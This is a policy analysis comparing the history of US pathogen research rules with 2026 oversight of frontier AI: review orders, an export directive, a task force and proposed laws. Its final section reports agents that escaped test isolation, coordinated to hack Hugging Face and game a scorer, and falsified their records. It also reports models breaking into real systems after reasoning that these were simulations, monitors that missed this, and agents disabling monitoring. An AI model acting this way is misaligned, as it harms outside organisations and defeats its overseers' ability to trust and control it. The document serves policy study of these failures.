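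Accidents then changed the debate. In the summer of 2014, CDC staff handled live anthrax that colleagues thought they had killed, and government scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October the White House cited such incidents when it paused new funding for some "gain-of-function" research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The pause covered work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, under a policy that required the health department to review proposals for work likely to create a potential pandemic pathogen. The department reviewed only a handful of projects over the next few years and kept the reviewers' names secret.

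In May 2024 the Biden administration combined the rules on dual-use research and pandemic pathogens into one policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to replace it and suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. Officials missed the deadline for the replacement. Reason (2025) quotes a former NIH contractor who had reviewed drafts and saw no practical reason for the delay. Forty projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, remained suspended in the meantime, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网.

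The new policy (United States Government, 2026), dated 20 July 2026, replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It bans federal funding for research on biological agents if the research has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as easier spread or resistance to treatment, and the result could seriously harm society. A single new review body must examine projects that might fall under the ban. Its members include scientists and experts on law enforcement and national security, and intelligence agencies can contribute information. Funding agencies still award the grants, but they must report each year to the national security adviser, among others, and the White House must approve their plans for carrying out the policy.

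Universities and scientists can't yet tell how strict the policy will be. One passage gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either November 2026 or January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps suspended projects on hold until NIH sets its own requirements. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control of such research, thinks the policy could be too loose or too strict. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), other experts said it might leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

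### Lists, accidents and purposes

Suppose a university team wants to test a vaccine and modifies a mild animal virus to infect human cells more easily. The virus is not on any list, and the team works carefully. The four kinds of American rules would treat this experiment very differently.

| Rule | What it depends on | Effect on this experiment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select agent rules | The name of the organism | None | New threats are not on the list |
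| Laboratory safety rules | The harm an accident could do | Require suitable containment | They don't stop anyone from publishing a dangerous method |
| The 2001 law on possession | The person's purpose | None, because the purpose is peaceful | Good intentions don't prevent accidents |
| The 2026 funding policy | What the experiment could produce | Requires review and may bar federal funding | Outcomes are hard to predict |

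A list of dangerous agents is easy to apply, because a laboratory either has plague bacteria or it doesn't. But officials didn't add the SARS virus until 2013, ten years after its outbreak. Many listed agents also occur in nature, where someone with microbiological training could collect them instead of ordering them.

Rules about outcomes can cover organisms that don't exist yet. The 2026 policy bans funding for the creation of "mirror" organisms, which nobody has made and which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. But such rules also create uncertainty for ordinary research. A scientist who studies drug resistance may struggle to show that the work could never produce a resistant strain. Tuberculosis usually spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, yet research on it accounted for about half of the suspended projects.

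Purpose matters to a prosecutor but has little effect on whether a germ will escape. The 2026 policy accounts for this by requiring a scientist who unexpectedly makes an agent more dangerous to stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Of the biology rules, this is the closest to a duty to report a misaligned AI model, because it applies to a harmful property that nobody intended. The federal review of frontier models works more like the select agent list, because a deceptive model that hacks poorly would not qualify for review.

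### Did security displace safety?

The security rules mostly added to the safety rules. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* describes laboratories that must follow the select agent rules, NIH's oversight of recombinant DNA and, in some cases, the Defense Department's own requirements. The select agent rules also made some safety measures compulsory by incorporating, from 1997, the government's standard manual on laboratory safety, which had until then been advice.

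The reporting requirement was created to catch thieves, but most of the reports have been about accidents. Of the 727 reports of theft, loss or release that laboratories filed between 2004 and 2010, 639 concerned releases, 88 concerned losses and none concerned theft. Investigators confirmed only one loss, a fungus sample that the FBI believes a shipping company destroyed. This evidence counts against the fifth premise of the lock-in argument, which says that tools built against adversaries work poorly against other failures.

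Reporting works only for accidents that staff know about, though. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that an Army laboratory in Utah had been shipping live anthrax spores for about a decade, to laboratories in all fifty states. Its staff believed they had killed the spores, so they didn't know there was a loss or release to report. Developers of a misaligned model could easily be just as unaware that something had gone wrong.

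Most laboratory work also falls outside the list. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that no overarching federal law with enforceable penalties covers laboratory safety and security, and calls the select agent programme a partial exception. This gap predates the security frame, since scientists helped to defeat bills in the 1970s that might have closed it. The frame may have helped to keep the gap open if legislators believed after 2002 that they had dealt with dangerous laboratories, but there is little direct evidence of that.

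Germany's experience suggests what a longer-lasting safety frame might have produced. Since 1900, Germany has required scientists who work with dangerous pathogens to have suitable training and a state licence. It treated bioterrorism mainly as part of the problem of infectious disease and passed no new biosecurity law in response to the events of 2001. But Germany had only hoaxes that year, so the country never faced the political pressure that followed five deaths in the United States.

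### What coming first protected

Civilian agencies kept control of biotechnology for decades after it became a security concern. Health and agriculture officials run the select agent programme. The Justice Department checks people's backgrounds, but the CDC decides whether they get access to the agents on its list. This counts against the premise that problems defined as security matters go to security bodies. Being first probably helped the CDC keep its role, since it already regulated shipments of infectious material in 1996. Expertise may have mattered just as much, because the CDC had the microbiologists, as the NSA had the mathematicians.

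Scientists also remained the most influential participants, although they now share that role with security experts. Public involvement has depended more on which body was in charge than on whether the issue was framed as safety or security. Asilomar's organisers kept the public out in 1975, NIH's committee then met in public, and the health department's review of pandemic research after 2017 was secret.

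The longest-lasting instrument, attaching safety rules to federal grants, came from the safety frame and was weak. NIH tied its guidelines to grants in 1976, and fifty years later the government was still using grants to control the most dangerous experiments. According to the 2026 policy, officials need further legislation to stop such work everywhere. The policy requires universities that receive federal money to report some of their privately funded research, but it can only encourage companies with no federal money to follow the rules. By the three tests, this reliance on funding is a better candidate for lock-in than the select agent rules. It has outlasted the period when scientists hoped to regulate themselves, replacing it would take an act of Congress, and Germany took a different approach. However, many scientists may still prefer it to a licensing law, so some of its persistence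 may come from present-day support.

The safety frame's head start therefore protected the civilian agencies better than it protected the safety rules. Supporters of those rules had two decades to seek a national statute before the first security law passed, and they never got one. Congress passed a security law within a year of Harris's order for plague bacteria, and two more within nine months of the anthrax letters. In 2025 and 2026, President Trump's administration suspended and replaced the funding policies without a vote in Congress, while the select agent rules, which rest on statutes, stayed in force.

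## Who reviews frontier models in the United States, and with what powers

Civilian agencies kept control of dangerous germs after bioterrorism became a national worry, partly because they were already overseeing them. The Commerce Department, also a civilian agency, was the first to review frontier AI models. It began testing them in 2024 and was still doing so when President Trump signed his order in June 2026. If problems defined as security matters go to security bodies, which bring their own participants and tools, Commerce's testers should have lost influence that year.

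### What officials already had

The reporting requirement in President Biden's 2023 order covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so developers could tell before training whether it applied. After Trump rescinded the order, Anthropic and OpenAI kept submitting models under voluntary agreements with NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST got access to each company's major new models before and after release. The agreements did not cover other frontier developers or provide for public reporting of the tests.

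Many of those other developers agreed to similar testing in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The institute supported a proposal by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier, who write about AI policy, for companies to give the Commerce testers access to any model with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release. The government could then look for threats without a new law. So a civilian alternative was already running when the White House wrote its order.

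Officials had been alarmed by the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model since the company announced it in April, and this created pressure to do more. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but cancelled because he found the text too regulatory. A leaked version gave the government 90 days to review a model before release. Because of his objection, the order he signed on 2 June cut this to 30 days. Little else of importance changed, and the choice of who would carry out the review apparently stayed the same.

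### The order, clause by clause

Most of Executive Order 14409 is about protecting computer networks. Section 2 gave military and civilian agencies 30 days to start strengthening their defences, and told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials could find and fix software flaws. It also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate. The White House therefore wanted to get these models to defenders as well as keep them from attackers.

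Section 3 puts three departments in charge of the review: the Treasury, the Department of War (a second name for the Defense Department since 2025) acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had 60 days to design the process and had to consult NIST, among others.

Under section 3(a), the departments develop a classified benchmark (a standard set of tests) for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The NSA's director sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, as appropriate, others in the Department of War. The order does not require the NSA's director to consult NIST, the agency with the testing agreements. NIST could advise on the design of the process, but it has no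 guaranteed say in which models the process covers.

Section 3(b) describes a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners," who get it before the public and whom the developer can help the government choose. Trump set no limit on how long the model may then stay with those partners, so a developer that follows the whole procedure could wait much longer than a month to release it publicly.

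Section 3(c) says that none of this authorises a mandatory licence. The order also has no procedure for a model that alarms its reviewers. They can ask the developer to wait, but they would need authority from another source to do more. Section 4, on criminal enforcement, doesn't provide that authority because it concerns people who use AI to break into computers.

The Congressional Research Service warned that the review could miss a dangerous model if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short. It also warned that gathering sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems would attract attackers.

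Developers also lost the certainty that Biden's order had given them about which models were covered. Training compute is easy to measure and known beforehand, according to a commentary in Tech Policy Press, but companies can stay under a compute limit or improve a model after training without much extra compute. Testing what the model can do avoids these problems, but if the test is classified, developers can't be sure which models it will select. The commentary argues that either kind of threshold should only decide which models get a closer look, and should be used alongside incident reporting and checks for changes made after training. Trump's order uses its benchmark to select models but doesn't specify what reviewers must look for afterwards.

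### The June export directive

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department telling it to cut off all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

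The department did not publish the letter or its legal basis. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks it most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the department's export regulations, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. The department can impose a licence requirement immediately, without asking for public comment, by sending a company an "is informed" letter. Officials have used such private letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment that might help foreign weapons programmes, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). They had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

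How well export law fits depends on what officials meant to control. If they meant the models' weights, the regulations could plausibly apply, but ordinary users never receive the weights, because the models run on Anthropic's servers. A control on the weights would mainly affect foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix whatever worried the government. Officials may instead have meant dangerous output, such as instructions for a cyberattack. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog objects that such output doesn't exist until someone asks for it, and that the Commerce Department has said potential access to technology doesn't count as releasing it.

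If officials meant any use of the models, the problem was instead that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. The House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access. The Biden administration had planned a formal export category for model weights, but Trump's officials rescinded that rule in May 2025, saying it would have stifled innovation, and had to improvise thirteen months later.

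The two sides also disagreed about the facts. According to David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that bypassed Fable's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon. Sacks said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, so the government used export controls as a last resort. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other companies' public models could also find. Outsiders could not check either account without the letter and the test results.

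The Commerce Department later withdrew the directive. While it was in force, Just Security urged the department to publish guidance on the threat, how to remove it, and whether other models might face the same restrictions. Without such guidance, another developer could learn from the case that the government was willing to stop a model, but not what would make it do so.

### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

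Hostility to Anthropic may explain some of this. In February 2026, the Department of War designated the company a "supply chain risk" after it tried to negotiate the terms on which the military could use its models on classified systems. OpenAI signed its own contract for such work the day after Anthropic's attempt. Rozenshtein calls the designation legally dubious. Anthropic challenged it in court, and the case was still pending when the Center for American Progress wrote about it in August.

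A vendetta against Anthropic might explain the harshness of the June letter, but not the government's wider interest in controlling releases. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the export directive as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. In June the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability, which suggests that capability was not its only concern. But two weeks later, officials also asked OpenAI, which had just won the Pentagon's business, to hold back a model.

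### GPT-5.6 and the power of a request

On 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners. The company said it had done so at the government's request and had told officials who the partners were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch.

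The delay lasted only 12 days, less than half of the 30 days in the order. But the framework for companies to volunteer under did not exist yet, and agencies had until 1 August to write it. In late June, OpenAI knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks before, but it could not have known what it was volunteering for or when its obligations would end.

Stratfor, a firm that analyses political risk for businesses, concluded in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. A twelve-day wait alone is unlikely to do that. Uncertainty may do more harm, since a company that can't predict a model's release date will struggle to make commitments to customers.

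### A framework that few people have read

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished and that companies would meet officials the next day to discuss it, but did not describe its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

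Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by September large companies had read the framework, while the White House had largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and right wanted it published, and several senators had written to the administration for details. Conner listed questions that were still open in mid-October, including which models the framework covers and whether a company that takes part may still share its models with foreign governments.

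Suppose a small company wants to publish the weights of a new model. It can ask officials whether the model is covered, but it can't check their answer against the classified benchmark. If the model is covered, the company can offer it to the government and then to trusted partners. The staged procedure doesn't suit the next step, public release, because the company can't withdraw published weights if somebody finds a problem. The framework may have a rule for this case, but unlike OpenAI and Google, which can plan around the rules for their own releases, the company can't plan around a rule it hasn't seen.

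The companies under review had access that legislators, academics and smaller competitors did not. This differs from the usual picture of a security monopoly, in which people with clearances keep everyone else out. The old tobacco arrangements in Congress had a similar membership and lasted without classification.

### A task force under the intelligence director

On September 29, the administration added a second arrangement when the heads of leading AI companies met Trump and signed a voluntary accord. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan built on independent audits and internal controls. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, though later White House statements list SpaceX in place of xAI. Microsoft, which also develops frontier models, did not sign. The Straits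 Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

Five days later Trump put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, a new task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other leaders: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies.

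An intelligence chief, Clayton, now led AI policy, as one would expect from the lock-in argument. But the accord relies on external auditors, internal controls and committees of company directors, which are standard tools of financial regulation rather than of intelligence agencies. Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that he may also let the industry set up a body to regulate itself, as American stockbrokers do. Clayton himself may have influenced the choice of tools more than his office did.

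The task force began work in mid-October by telling developers to report incidents. It warned them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). But it has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026), so it is unclear what it could do to a developer that failed to report an incident.

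On 3 December the six signatories met the task force and accepted deadlines. By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to set minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have independent directors review its compliance. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls will "monitor the alignment of models" so that the models don't get into computer systems unexpectedly.

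These commitments go beyond the June order, which does not mention alignment. They are also easier for the public to follow, because the White House published them within hours of the meeting. But each company hires its own auditor, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no set deadline.

### Who decides, and who can object

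By December 2026 the federal government had at least five ways of examining a frontier model or holding one back:

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who takes part | Power to stop a release | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST agreements, from 2024 | Commerce Department testers run the tests | Companies that volunteer | None | Little, since nothing requires reports |
| The June order and its framework | The NSA's director sets the threshold | Companies that volunteer, and trusted partners | None in the order | The order, but not the benchmark or the framework |
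| Export directive | Commerce Department | The company that gets the letter | Yes, by requiring a licence | What the company chooses to reveal |
| Request to delay, as with GPT-5.6 | Administration officials | The company and its partners | Only if the company agrees | What the company chooses to reveal |
| September accord | Each company, with the task force watching | Six companies and their auditors | None | The commitments and deadlines |

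Only the export directive could legally stop a company, and Congress wrote the law behind it with other technologies in mind. The accord involves the least secrecy of these arrangements, but it has no legal force.

A developer has few ways to challenge any of these decisions. Under Section 5, the June order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. The government will share its benchmark results with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might not know why its model counted as covered. The 2018 export law exempts the Commerce Department from the statute under which people usually sue federal agencies. A company can still argue that officials broke the Constitution or went beyond the law, but a lawsuit takes months, and the model may be outdated by then. Both Anthropic and the government signalled in June that they wanted a quick settlement, which suited both better than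 a ruling. Researchers and customers who lose access to a model are in an even weaker position, because the government did not address its letter to them.

### Licensing, or a sensible first step?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that these measures together amount to de facto licensing, because the government decides what standards a model has to meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. No single measure would amount to licensing, but after the June directive every developer understood that refusing might have consequences. Conner worries most about abuse. Since the rules are secret, an administration could give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the Democrats, or delay one company's model to help a rival in which the president's family had invested. There is no evidence that either has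 happened.

Critics on the right share some of this concern. The James Madison Institute warned in May, before Trump signed anything, that officials would eventually use any regulatory choke point as a political tool, even if their intentions were good.

The White House presents the order as voluntary cooperation, and the order explicitly disclaims licensing. A 30-day preview is a modest request for a model that might help people attack hospitals or banks, and both known interventions were brief. Officials also had reason to fear that a slower process would come too late, because models' hacking ability was improving with each release. Some likely opponents accept part of this case. Days before the letter arrived, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for a government power to block dangerous models, provided that outside experts assessed the risk and the law prevented political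 favouritism. Conner also thinks the executive may sometimes need to restrict a model, and accepts that another administration might have acted the same way over Mythos.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether the government may stop a release without published rules, and less about whether it should ever stop one. A formal licence has a legal standard, an official who must give reasons and usually some kind of appeal. The "is informed" letter Anthropic received in June went further than de facto licensing in one respect, because it did impose a licence requirement, but it came with none of those protections. OpenAI received a request, with Anthropic's letter as a recent example of what the government could do. Two companies are too few to call this a system. If a third developer declined such a request, released its model and suffered no reprisal, Conner's argument would look much weaker.

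Just Security predicted in June that courts would quickly block any permit scheme without a basis in statute. That may be right about a formal scheme, but if a company agrees to wait, there is nothing for a court to block.

### How much the frame explains

The security frame helps explain why this administration acted at all. Its officials had spent more than a year removing rules on AI, and the cancelled signing suggests that the president still disliked regulation in late May. The danger from foreign hackers gave them a reason to review models before release without defending regulation in general. Mythos was probably just as important, since officials asked for access to models before release within two months of learning what Mythos could do.

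Expertise explains the choice of the NSA more simply than the national security frame does. The agency has expert hackers and secret knowledge of real attacks, and Biden had already given it the classified cyber tests in 2024, so any administration that wanted to measure hacking ability would have involved it. But expertise doesn't explain why NIST has no guaranteed say in setting the threshold, or why the order selects models only by their hacking ability when NIST's testers had looked at other dangers. A reluctance to regulate explains these choices about as well as the frame does, since officials who want few rules will also prefer a narrow test. Both causes would lead to the same choices, so the 2026 record isn't enough to tell them apart.

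The directive owes more to the legal tools available. Officials who wanted to stop a model within a day had no AI law to use, but the Commerce Department could send a letter that took effect on delivery. That is why they responded to a reported flaw in a model's safeguards by banning foreigners from using it. The ban did not address misuse by American criminals, for whom a jailbreak works the same way, and the old encryption controls had the same gap. Commerce also houses NIST, so it had both a cooperative tool and a coercive one, and in June its leaders used the coercive one.

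The events of 2026 therefore give fairly good support to Premise 2, that problems defined as security matters go to security bodies. The NSA sets the threshold, an intelligence chief leads the task force, and the civilian role has shrunk but not disappeared. The evidence for Premise 3 is weaker. The classified benchmark and the export letter are tools of security agencies, but the people they admitted were mostly executives of the companies under review, and auditors and board committees were added in the autumn. A settled security monopoly also seems unlikely because the leaders changed their methods so much in six months.

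### What Congress could change

None of the new arrangements is based on a statute about frontier models, so the next president could cancel the order, the framework and the task force in a day. Legislation would last longer, and the proposals differ on who would be in charge.

The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to foreigners' use of American technology over the internet. This would fix the main legal weakness in the June directive and keep the decision with the Commerce Department's export officials. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require developers to evaluate certain models before deployment, though its title suggests that its sponsors are more concerned with discrimination than hacking. A discussion draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act combines transparency rules with security testing of frontier models.

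Two further bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, respond more directly to the events of 2026. The Center for American Progress describes them as early attempts to address some of the gaps it sees. The Center wants a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with public disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president. In November, Representative Lori Trahan released a new version of the Frontier Act. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI systems that improve themselves, and sets a federal minimum for AI law, which states could still exceed. The same week, California was considering emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies.

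The new risk category might affect where models are reviewed more than a change of agency would. A company's AI could speed up its own development without attacking anyone, so the NSA's benchmark would be the wrong test and someone would have to build another. Whoever built it would have a reason to examine how models behave as well as how well they hack.

Any licensing law would probably involve the courts too. If judges treat a model's software or output as speech, as they treated encryption code in the 1990s, the First Amendment would require clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, and the government would have to justify each refusal. A developer could then ask a judge to examine the benchmark used to delay its model. The judge might refuse, since the Supreme Court declined in 1981 to check the Navy's environmental studies because the plans behind them were secret.

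## What happens to rules about alignment

Premise 5 of the lock-in argument holds that tools built against adversaries are poorly suited to alignment failures. In 2026, AI agents working on hacking exercises at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations' computers that nobody had meant them to touch. Treating these events only as hacking misses why the agents did it, but security tools were rather good at stopping them, which partly counts against the premise.

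### What a model can do and what it tends to do

To measure hacking ability, testers ask a model to break into a practice system and score how far it gets. They usually turn off its safeguards to find out the most it could do for a capable attacker. To measure a tendency, they have to observe what the model does without being asked. They give it a task in which breaking a rule would help, and count how often it breaks it. The result depends heavily on the situation they choose and on whether the model takes it to be real.

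Suppose a company runs two models on a million ordinary tasks each. The numbers are invented:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate when it tries to break into a system | 80% | 5% |
| How often it tries without being asked | 1 task in 100,000 | 1 task in 100 |
| Unasked attempts in a million tasks | 10 | 10,000 |
| Unasked break-ins | 8 | 500 |

A threshold between 5% and 80% would select A for review and let B through, although B breaks in more than sixty times as often as A. A is still worrying because criminals could do far more damage with it. But B can also do harm without hacking anything. A model that deletes a failing test, or reports that a safety experiment worked when it didn't, needs only the permissions it already has. The federal review selects models by hacking ability alone, so B might never reach the reviewers, even if they were prepared to look for such behavior.

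Real models also differ in this way. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic described simulating one of its break-ins, using a hacking exercise that could not be solved within the permitted systems. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, misbehaved in about 30%. Mythos 5.1 is presumably at least as good at hacking as its predecessor, so a test of hacking skill would not have shown the improvement.

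The tendency figures are less reliable than a skill score, though. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the 30% implies for real use.

### Agents that left their exercises

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines what happened next. Two staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from another organisation spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and written. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

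OpenAI first said that the agents were looking for the answers to their test. METR concluded instead that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they had already worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating. They expected the scorer to check how they had got those answers, although it did not.

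The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. They joined in to help the other agents cheat. Some also falsified parts of their own records. In the cases METR saw, they were trying to fool the scorer rather than people, though the records could also have misled a human reader.

Anthropic found four incidents, the earliest from January 2026. In each, the model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. On 30 July the company described the three incidents it then knew about as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation, but it had changed its assessment by September.

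Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in its break-in and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more readily, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

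The other models failed differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it had no authorisation. An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, stopped as soon as it realised its target was real, but carried on in most reruns. Stating more clearly what was permitted might therefore have helped with Opus 4.7, but would probably have helped much less with Mythos 5.

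Security tools worked, or would have worked, in both companies' cases. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. Anthropic found that if the filters it uses to stop customers from hacking with Claude Fable 5 had been on, they would have blocked its three main incidents. But one of Anthropic's newer monitors, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real.

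This is the best evidence so far against premise 5. Filters designed to stop criminals would have caught a misaligned model that a monitor designed for misaligned models would have missed. But they would have worked only because the misalignment took the form of hacking, which the filters are built to detect. No one could have learned from them why the agents hacked, or whether the next model would.

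### What officials called it

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told KQED that the United States might have responded with indictments or sanctions if a foreign state had broken into Hugging Face. No person had intended this attack, so officials turned to OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes how 15 states demanded an explanation for what they called a security breach, which they blamed on inadequate safeguards and oversight.

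California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The headline of the Attorney General's press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), refers to "Cybersecurity Incidents", but the lawsuit, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, is much more about how the models behave. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that they are unpredictable, that they often deceive people to complete their tasks, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses the company of withholding details of those incidents from his investigators.

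Bonta sued under public nuisance and unfair competition laws, so the court does not have to decide whether the attack was hacking or misalignment. He has to show that OpenAI endangered or misled the public. He dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a setting they could escape from.

Describing an incident as an alignment failure doesn't necessarily make stricter rules more likely. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson described the problem as misaligned behaviour that every major AI lab has encountered, and said the suit appeared to single OpenAI out. An unsolved scientific problem that all companies share is easier to excuse than a badly guarded test.

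Alignment also appears in the commitments six companies made to the federal task force in December, but only as a safeguard against unexpected break-ins. Supporters of the security frame had hoped security policy would extend to alignment in this way, but this wording barely covers a model that misleads its developer without breaking into anything.

### The tools, one at a time

Policy made under the security frame has mostly left out **alignment evaluations before release**. The June order lets officials have a model for up to 30 days, long enough to test it for deception, but doesn't call for such tests. In a 2024 security memorandum, President Biden had asked the Commerce Department's testers to check whether models could act maliciously on their own. Three days after the June order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded that memorandum.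 The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, describes the change as moving testing in-house from a civilian standards body.

The companies' own evaluations are not yet a good model for officials to copy. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. The company had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real.

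**Incident reporting** gets more support because security officials already rely on it. NSPM-11 counts unintentional malfunctions as well as attacks as AI incidents, but it covers only the government's own systems. California's SB 53, which comes from the safety frame, failed its first big test when it did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack to the state. The law excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running.

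METR wants companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The researchers would ask what "motives" the agents had and how training produced them. A report written for security officials could easily leave out motives and training, because the officials mainly need to know how an intruder got in and what it stole.

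The review of frontier models also does little for visibility into models that companies use only in-house, because it is built around releases. On 8 July, the day OpenAI's agents started their exercises, Axios reported that officials had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. The attack involved a version of GPT-5.6, but the main model was one that OpenAI had not released. The clearance may have been reasonable for a product with its safeguards on, but it had no bearing on what the company was running internally. In October, Boone reports, OpenAI disclosed that agents deployed inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. SB 53's quarterly assessments come closest to a rule on visibility into in-house models.

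Treating AI as a national security issue hinders public outside audits but still allows audits by people with security clearances. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluations. These centres already have secure buildings and expert staff, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. But the proposal concerns tests of hacking ability, so someone would still have to add tests of how models behave.

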